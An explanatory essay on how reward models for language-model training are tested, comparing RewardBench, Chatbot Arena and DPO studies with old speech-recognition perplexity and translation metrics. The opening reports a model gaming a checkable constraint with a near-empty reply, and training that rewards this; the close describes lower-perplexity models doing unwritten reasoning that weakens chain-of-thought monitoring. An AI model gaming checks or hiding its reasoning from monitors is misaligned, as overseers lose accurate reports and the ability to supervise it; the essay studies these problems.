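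One study examined requests with an added constraint that a program can check. When DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in an explanation, it replied only "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and passed the check. Three language models rated this reply 2.00 out of 10 on average, compared with 9.33 for its answer to the same request without the constraint. Training on such checks encourages the same behaviour. After such training, the share of constraints met by a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters rose from 22.2% to 41.4%, but the quality of its responses fell from 3.98 to 2.16 and their average length fell from 485 tokens to 152.

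Yoon and colleagues used Bayes' rule to work out what the reward was missing:

P(response | request, constraint) is proportional to P(constraint | request, response) × P(response | request)

The program's check covers the first factor, but nothing in the reward covers the second, which is how natural the response is as an answer to the request. The product of the two factors is the noisy-channel formula from speech recognition, with the check in place of the channel model. The paper cites no work on speech or translation for this formula, and the resemblance most likely arises because both versions follow directly from Bayes' rule.

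To remedy this, the researchers added a reward based on the average log-probability per token that the original model gave to the response, given the request alone. The average rose from −1.50 to −0.68, so perplexity fell from 4.5 to 2.0. However, quality fell to 1.91, and the average response grew to 1,677 tokens. The policy had learned to repeat itself, and only 18% of the two-token sequences in its responses were distinct, compared with 71% for the original model.

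Training on the checks alone had already reduced quality from 3.98 to 2.16, so the likelihood bonus doesn't explain most of the fall to 1.91. But the bonus failed to restore quality, and it turned responses that were too short into ones that were far too long. Dividing the log-likelihood by length made this possible. If a 100-token response has an average log-probability of −1.5 per token, adding 900 tokens of repetition at −0.1 each raises the average to −0.24.

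The team's solution, CALIF, rewards likelihood only within limits. For each prompt, the original model writes one response with the constraint and one without it. The likelihood of the first response given the request alone sets the lower limit, and that of the second sets the upper limit. A response that passes the check gets a small bonus if its likelihood is between the limits, only the reward for the check if it is below them, and no reward if it is above them. With this reward, the Qwen3 model's quality was 4.01 and its responses averaged 550 tokens.

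However, this made the gain on the constraints smaller. The model went from meeting 22.2% of them to 28.8%. A stronger KL penalty could also preserve quality, but the model then met only 23.0% of the constraints, hardly more than before training.

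## Testing a reward model

A developer who has trained several reward models has to choose one before running reinforcement learning. The usual tests are familiar from language modelling. Developers compute each model's average loss or accuracy on comparisons held out from training, and check how it ranks on a public benchmark. After reinforcement learning, people compare responses from the tuned language models. Researchers throughout machine learning use held-out data, so its use here is not evidence of borrowing. But speech researchers had found by the late 1990s that a good score on held-out text did not guarantee a good speech recogniser, and a reward model's good score on held-out comparisons likewise does not guarantee a good tuned language model.

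### Loss, accuracy and confidence

The exponential of a reward model's average pairwise logistic loss is a perplexity, just as the exponential of a language model's average cross-entropy loss is. A reward model that gives every pair of responses equal scores has a loss of 0.693 and a perplexity of 2, the same as tossing a coin. A loss of 0.60 corresponds to a perplexity of 1.82, which means that the probabilities the model gives to the responses people chose have a geometric mean of 55%.

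Perplexity can also rise above 2. The table compares two imaginary reward models that are right equally often.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Probability it gives its own choice | Loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 2.00 |
| Cautious | 75% | 75% | 0.56 | 1.75 |
| Overconfident | 75% | 99% | 1.16 | 3.19 |

The overconfident model does worse than a coin toss because its predictions are near-certain even when they are wrong. Dividing all its rewards by 4.2 would turn it into the cautious model without changing the order of any two responses, so best-of-n sampling would give the same results. In reinforcement learning, the division would have the same effect as making the KL penalty 4.2 times as strong. A developer who rescales rewards to a fixed spread, as Ziegler's team did, would see no difference between the two models. The loss therefore partly measures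 the scale of the rewards, which may not affect the tuned model.

Disagreement between people also limits both measures. If 80% of people prefer the same response in every pair, the best possible reward model is right 80% of the time and has a loss of 0.50, or a perplexity of 1.65. Language models have a similar limit, since nobody can predict every next word.

### Perplexity and word errors

Speech engineers had some reason to trust perplexity. Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* describes an experiment by Lee and Chen, who changed a recogniser's language model and kept everything else the same. Replacing a bigram model with a trigram model lowered perplexity from 110 to 58 and the word error rate from 7.4% to 5.1%.

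The relationship between perplexity and error rate was weaker when the language models differed in more than the length of their word sequences. In *Evaluation Metrics for Language Models*, Chen, Beeferman and Rosenfeld (1998) built more than thirty models and compared their perplexities with their error rates. Perplexity predicted errors very well for n-gram models trained on the right kind of text, but not for other models. The researchers tried several alternatives to perplexity and concluded that none predicted errors accurately enough to be useful. In *Towards Improved Language Model Evaluation Measures*, Clarkson and Robinson (1999) called the weak correlation a major problem for anyone developing language models.

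Perplexity can mislead because a language model can improve on it and still cause a recognition error. Suppose a speaker says "meet", which sounds the same as "meat". One model gives "meet" a probability of 0.02 and "meat" 0.01. Another gives them 0.04 and 0.05. The second model has the better perplexity on this word because it gave the correct word twice the probability, but its recogniser writes "meat". Perplexity doesn't capture this error because it depends only on the probability of the correct word, not on whether another word scores higher.

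*A New Metric for Stochastic Language Model Evaluation* (Ito, Kohda and Ostendorf, 1999) proposed an alternative to perplexity that compares the score of the actual word with that of the highest-scoring word in the same context. This measure agreed better with speech recognition accuracy than perplexity did. It is a margin, much like the difference in reward between two responses.

In 2000, Rosenfeld wrote that attempts to replace perplexity had met with limited success, and that the final test of a language model was the application's error rate. He also described how sensitive the models were to their training text. A model trained on Dow Jones news had twice the perplexity on Associated Press news from the same period as on Dow Jones news, though a reader would hardly notice a difference in style.

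### Ranking systems from pairwise results

Speech engineers can count the words a recogniser gets wrong. For translation systems and chatbots, the nearest equivalent is how often people prefer one system's output to another's. But a system wins more often when it faces weak rivals, so researchers use the results to estimate each system's strength.

Chess players do this with Elo ratings. The predicted chance of winning depends on the gap between two ratings:

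P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^−(gap/400))

In the Elo rating system, a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning. Elo is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale, with one point of reward equal to about 174 Elo points. After each game, the winner gains a fixed number of points multiplied by 1 − p, where p is the winner's predicted chance of winning. If the fixed number is 32, a player who wins with a predicted chance of 36% gains about 20 points. Gradient descent on the pairwise logistic loss makes the same correction, except that it adjusts a whole network instead of one number per player.

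Askell and colleagues fitted Elo scores to people's choices between Anthropic's models. Participants asked for help with any task that could be done in text, saw two responses and usually had to pick the more helpful and honest one. Anthropic used the same interface to compare models and to collect human feedback.

WMT's organisers ranked translation systems from 2014 to 2016 with TrueSkill, which Microsoft had developed to match players of online games. TrueSkill keeps an estimate of each system's skill and of its uncertainty. A surprising result changes the estimate more than an expected one, and any result has more effect on a system with few judgements so far. Ralf Herbrich, one of TrueSkill's creators, also co-wrote the 1999 paper on learning to rank that Hopkins and May cite for their method of tuning translation systems.

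Chatbot Arena is a website where people put questions to two anonymous models and vote for the better response. It fits a Bradley-Terry model to all the votes together, so the order of the votes doesn't matter. WMT took its rating method from games, and Chatbot Arena's method has long been used for games and in statistics, so the two methods most likely share a distant common source.

### RewardBench and its successor

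In 2024, Nathan Lambert and colleagues released RewardBench, the first public benchmark for reward models. It has 2,985 prompts, each with a better and a worse response, in four categories: chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. A reward model gets a pair right if it gives the better response the higher score. RewardBench has a public leaderboard and became the most widely used test of its kind.

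Its successor, *RewardBench 2*, has 1,865 prompts. About 70% of them are previously unused questions from real conversations with chatbots, so developers are less likely to have trained on them. For most prompts, the reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing gives 25% instead of 50%. In one category, the correct response is the one that follows an exact instruction, such as answering without the letter "u". The model with the best overall score, 84.1%, got only 66.3% in this category.

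Another category has questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good reward model should score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the difference between its scores for "red" and "green" should be no larger than the difference between its scores for correct and wrong answers. Otherwise, reinforcement learning would train the policy more strongly to favour one colour than to answer correctly.

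Models scored about 20 points lower on average on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench. The new questions are harder, but part of the drop comes from comparing the correct response with three wrong ones instead of one. A reward model that ranks 90% of separate pairs correctly would score the correct response above all three wrong ones only 73% of the time if the comparisons were independent.

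The researchers also suspected that some developers had tuned their reward models to the original test. The two benchmarks agreed less closely on other developers' models than on those the researchers had trained themselves.

### Does a higher score produce a better model?

*RewardBench 2* tested 113 reward models with best-of-n sampling. The language model Tülu 3 8B generated 16 responses to each question from seven tests, including tests of mathematics, code and factual knowledge, and each reward model picked one. The reward models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on the seven tests. *RM-Bench* (2024) also found that reward models with higher benchmark scores produced larger gains from best-of-n sampling in mathematics and code.

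The benchmark was much less useful for predicting the results of reinforcement learning. *RewardBench 2* tuned the same language model with PPO, using 17 different reward models. The language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests before tuning, and a version tuned with DPO on the same preference data averaged 60.3. The weakest reward models gave worse results, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all produced models about as good as the DPO version.

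Some of the best reward models on the leaderboard hardly improved the policy. They had started from a different language model than the policy, or had been trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Even a small mismatch could cause problems. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct worked badly for Tülu 3 8B, although both come from the same pretrained Llama model. The researchers advise developers to train their own reward model with a leading model's recipe instead of downloading the leading model itself.

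This contrast between best-of-n and PPO is plausible because best-of-16 chooses among ordinary responses from the original model, which resemble those in a benchmark. Reinforcement learning moves the policy towards responses that the benchmark may not cover. Similarly, in Rosenfeld's example of two news agencies, a test on one source can be a poor predictor of performance on the other.

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested nine reward models by tuning a language model with each and having real users judge the results. Each reward model scored 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts. For every prompt, the researchers paired the highest-scoring response with a random one of the others, then used DPO to tune a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs. They put the nine tuned models on Chatbot Arena for six days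 and collected 12,190 votes, including votes on a few untuned models.

The middle column of the table shows how often each reward model preferred a correct answer to an incorrect one. The right-hand column shows the Arena score of the language model tuned with that reward model.

| Reward model | Accuracy on correct answers | Arena score after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 69% | 1216 |
| Athene 8B | 62% | 1209 |
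| InternLM2 7B | 60% | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 64% | 1200 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 61% | 1189 |
| None (untuned Llama) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 61% | 1176 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56% | 1173 |
| InternLM2 20B | 63% | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 61% | 1172 |

Four of the nine reward models, including the largest, brought no improvement. InternLM2's 7-billion-parameter reward model was less accurate than its 20-billion-parameter one but produced a better chatbot. The differences between the chatbots were modest, though. The best scored 44 points higher than the worst, so people would prefer it about 56% of the time.

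Accuracy on a collection of 16,038 human choices predicted the Arena scores better than accuracy at picking correct answers. Even the best judge on that collection, a group of language models voting together, agreed with people only 69% of the time. The original RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena scores, so among these leading reward models, those ranked higher on its leaderboard tended to produce worse chatbots.

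Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the Arena results, but with only nine models, that is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95. They also tried many measures on many categories of prompt, and the best of many correlations will be high partly by chance. Their most useful suggestion is that a reward model's score on its worst category may matter more than its average score, because a policy can exploit any weakness during training.

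Later studies also disagree about how well benchmark accuracy predicts the quality of the trained policy. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) describes reinforcement learning with 17 reward models. Accuracy on M-RewardBench, a multilingual benchmark, explained less than 10% of the variation in results, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark, CARE, explained more than 60%. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) uses the term "proxy gap" for the difference between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it produces, and reports that its own benchmark predicts that quality better than others do.

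Most of these benchmarks come with evidence that they predict results better than other benchmarks do. The researchers who build a benchmark also choose the language model, the training method and the final tests, so these claims are hard to compare.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) found a similar problem outside text, when it tested several reward-learning methods on 12 control tasks. The reward models differed markedly in log-likelihood on held-out preferences, but the policies trained on them performed about equally well. This is the closest match to the old finding about perplexity and word errors, because perplexity is also calculated from log-likelihood.

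### Right choices for the wrong reasons

Accuracy also doesn't show why a reward model preferred a response. Huo and colleagues give the example of a short, correct answer about what mitochondria do in a cell and a long, wrong one. A reward model scored them 1.23 and −0.92, but the difference could be due to correctness, length or both. If the reward model favours short answers, a policy could increase its reward during reinforcement learning by writing shorter answers that are no more often correct.

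*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two reward models that explain their choices, the general language model Qwen3-14B and the specialised reward model RRM-32B. Their accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. The researchers then used each one to tune the same 8-billion-parameter language model. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but only the model trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of its abilities, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

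A reward model can choose the better response for a bad reason, which Lai and colleagues call "spurious correctness". In one example, a person says that their presentation went terribly. The better response is sympathetic, and the worse one lectures them about anxiety. A reward model picked the sympathetic response, but only because that response used a bulleted list. On HelpSteer3, one of the three benchmarks, 59% of RRM-32B's correct choices had unsound explanations, compared with 40% of Qwen3-14B's.

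Ordinary training, which rewards only correct choices, can make a reward model's explanations less sound. Training Qwen3-14B this way raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5%, but also raised the share of unsound explanations among its correct choices from 40.0% to 46.9%. When the model was rewarded only if both the choice and the explanation were right, accuracy reached 76.3% and the share of unsound explanations fell to 29.2%.

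The measurements depend heavily on another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, which wrote the reference explanations and judged whether other explanations matched them. As expected given that role, its own explanations had the fewest faults on all three benchmarks. The researchers checked its judgements against those of human annotators. It is also uncertain whether a written explanation reflects how a model made its choice. Still, the two training runs show that reward models with nearly identical accuracy can have very different effects.

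### How translation researchers tested their scores

Translation researchers had been testing automatic scores for much longer. Since 2008, WMT has run a metrics task alongside its translation task. Teams submit automatic metrics, and the organisers apply them to the competing systems' translations and compare the results with human judgements, both for whole systems and for individual sentences.

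For years, the sentence-level test used a version of Kendall's tau. This takes the number of pairs the metric ranked in the same order as people, subtracts the number it ranked in the opposite order, and divides by the total. RewardBench's accuracy is the same measure, apart from the scale and the treatment of ties. A reward model that ranks 75% of pairs correctly would have a tau of 0.5.

The metrics also came to resemble reward models. Researchers at Unbabel, a translation company, published COMET in 2020. It is built on a pretrained multilingual model and takes as input the source sentence, the machine translation and a human reference. One version is trained to predict human scores, and another is trained on pairs of better and worse translations. Later versions need only the source and the translation, which correspond to a reward model's prompt and response. BLEURT, which Google published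 the same year, trains a pretrained language model first on millions of artificially altered sentences and then on WMT's human ratings. The first of these stages had much the same purpose as Anthropic's pretraining on forum votes.

Neither Frick and colleagues nor *RewardBench 2* cites COMET or the metrics task. The tests are so similar that researchers in one field could easily have used the other's methods, but these papers contain no evidence that they did, which suggests that the two fields developed their tests separately.

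A closer look at the metrics task might have helped, because in 2020 Nitika Mathur and colleagues showed that a few very bad translation systems could greatly inflate a metric's correlation with human judgement. Almost any metric can separate terrible systems from good ones, but developers usually need to choose among good ones. The 113 models in the best-of-n test also had a wide range of benchmark scores, so the correlation of 0.87 may be less useful to someone choosing among the top models. The PPO results fit this pattern, since the benchmark could identify poor reward models but not rank the decent ones.

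WMT focuses mainly on ranking whole systems, though. In the experiment by Frick's team, a reward model's ability to rank 20 chatbots had almost no correlation with the quality of the language model it helped to tune, but its accuracy on individual pairs did correlate with that quality.

A reward model can rank whole systems if they all answer the same prompts, because the arbitrary zero point for each prompt then cancels out. In practice, reward models may learn something like a common scale across prompts, although the Bradley-Terry loss doesn't require it. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) tried to predict a language model's average reward from the prompt alone. For one reward model, a simple linear formula explained 46% to 59% of the variation across prompts, depending on the language model.

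### Tuned models that rank the worse text higher

Researchers can also test how the tuned language model itself ranks responses, by checking whether it gives the preferred response a higher probability than the other one. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that most leading tuned models ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common preference datasets, although many people had assumed that preference training would teach this ranking.

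On one dataset, four widely used models ranked the preferred response higher 53% to 54% of the time when the researchers divided log-probabilities by length, and only 40% to 42% of the time without the division. Preferred responses are usually longer, which lowers their probability. The researchers calculated that if training had reached the best policy under the KL penalty, each model's typical accuracy without the division would have been between 93% and 99%.

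DPO can reduce its loss without making the language model more likely to write the preferred response than the rejected one. Suppose the reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −50, and training changes these to −56 and −53. With β at 0.1, the margin rises from 0 to 0.7 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.40. The implicit reward is now higher for the preferred response, so the pair would count as correct on a reward model benchmark. But the language model is still about 20 times as likely to write the rejected response. Chen and colleagues proved that even mild ranking errors in the reference model can be almost impossible for DPO to reverse, and found that training rarely reversed them in practice.

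This doesn't necessarily make the tuned model bad, because users see what the model writes, and it may never write either of the two responses in a test pair. The researchers don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. Early in training, ranking accuracy rose along with the share of people or judges who preferred the model's responses. Once the model had moved far from the reference model, the two measures went in opposite directions.

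### Perplexity as a measure of progress

Laboratories still track pretraining by held-out loss, despite its old weaknesses. Pachocki wrote in November 2026 that publishing OpenAI's figures would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position, but that shared safety measures were more urgent. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI put the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and said that a model at about 0.76 had started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics.

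A drop from 0.99 to 0.76 lowers perplexity by about 15% if the logarithms are binary, or 20% if they are natural. By Rosenfeld's rule of thumb for speech recognition, that would be noteworthy but not exceptional. Here it is the difference between an early chatbot and a system that does original mathematics. Pretraining doesn't explain all of the improvement, because later training and written reasoning also contributed. OpenAI notes that reasoning before an answer does not reduce perplexity.

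In an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain found that OpenAI's figures began improving faster in February 2026. Pachocki hopes that such figures will help companies agree on a safe pace of development, perhaps with a limit on how low perplexity may go. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) called perplexity a good candidate for one such measure. He also quoted a commentator who was unsure that perplexity was exactly the right measure but preferred it to counting computing power, because much recent progress seems to come from using that power more efficiently.

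The familiar objection is that a model can improve without any change in perplexity. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated that scores on an index of general capabilities rose 52% as fast among open reasoning models with the same perplexity as they did for the best open models overall (margin of error 35% to 75%). If the same holds for the leading companies' models, limiting perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it does, especially if companies responded by putting more effort into later training.

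A limit might still slow the abilities that are hardest to monitor. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more work without writing out their reasoning. Developers often read that reasoning to check what a model is doing, so a model that scores better on perplexity, the oldest test in language modelling, may also be harder to supervise.
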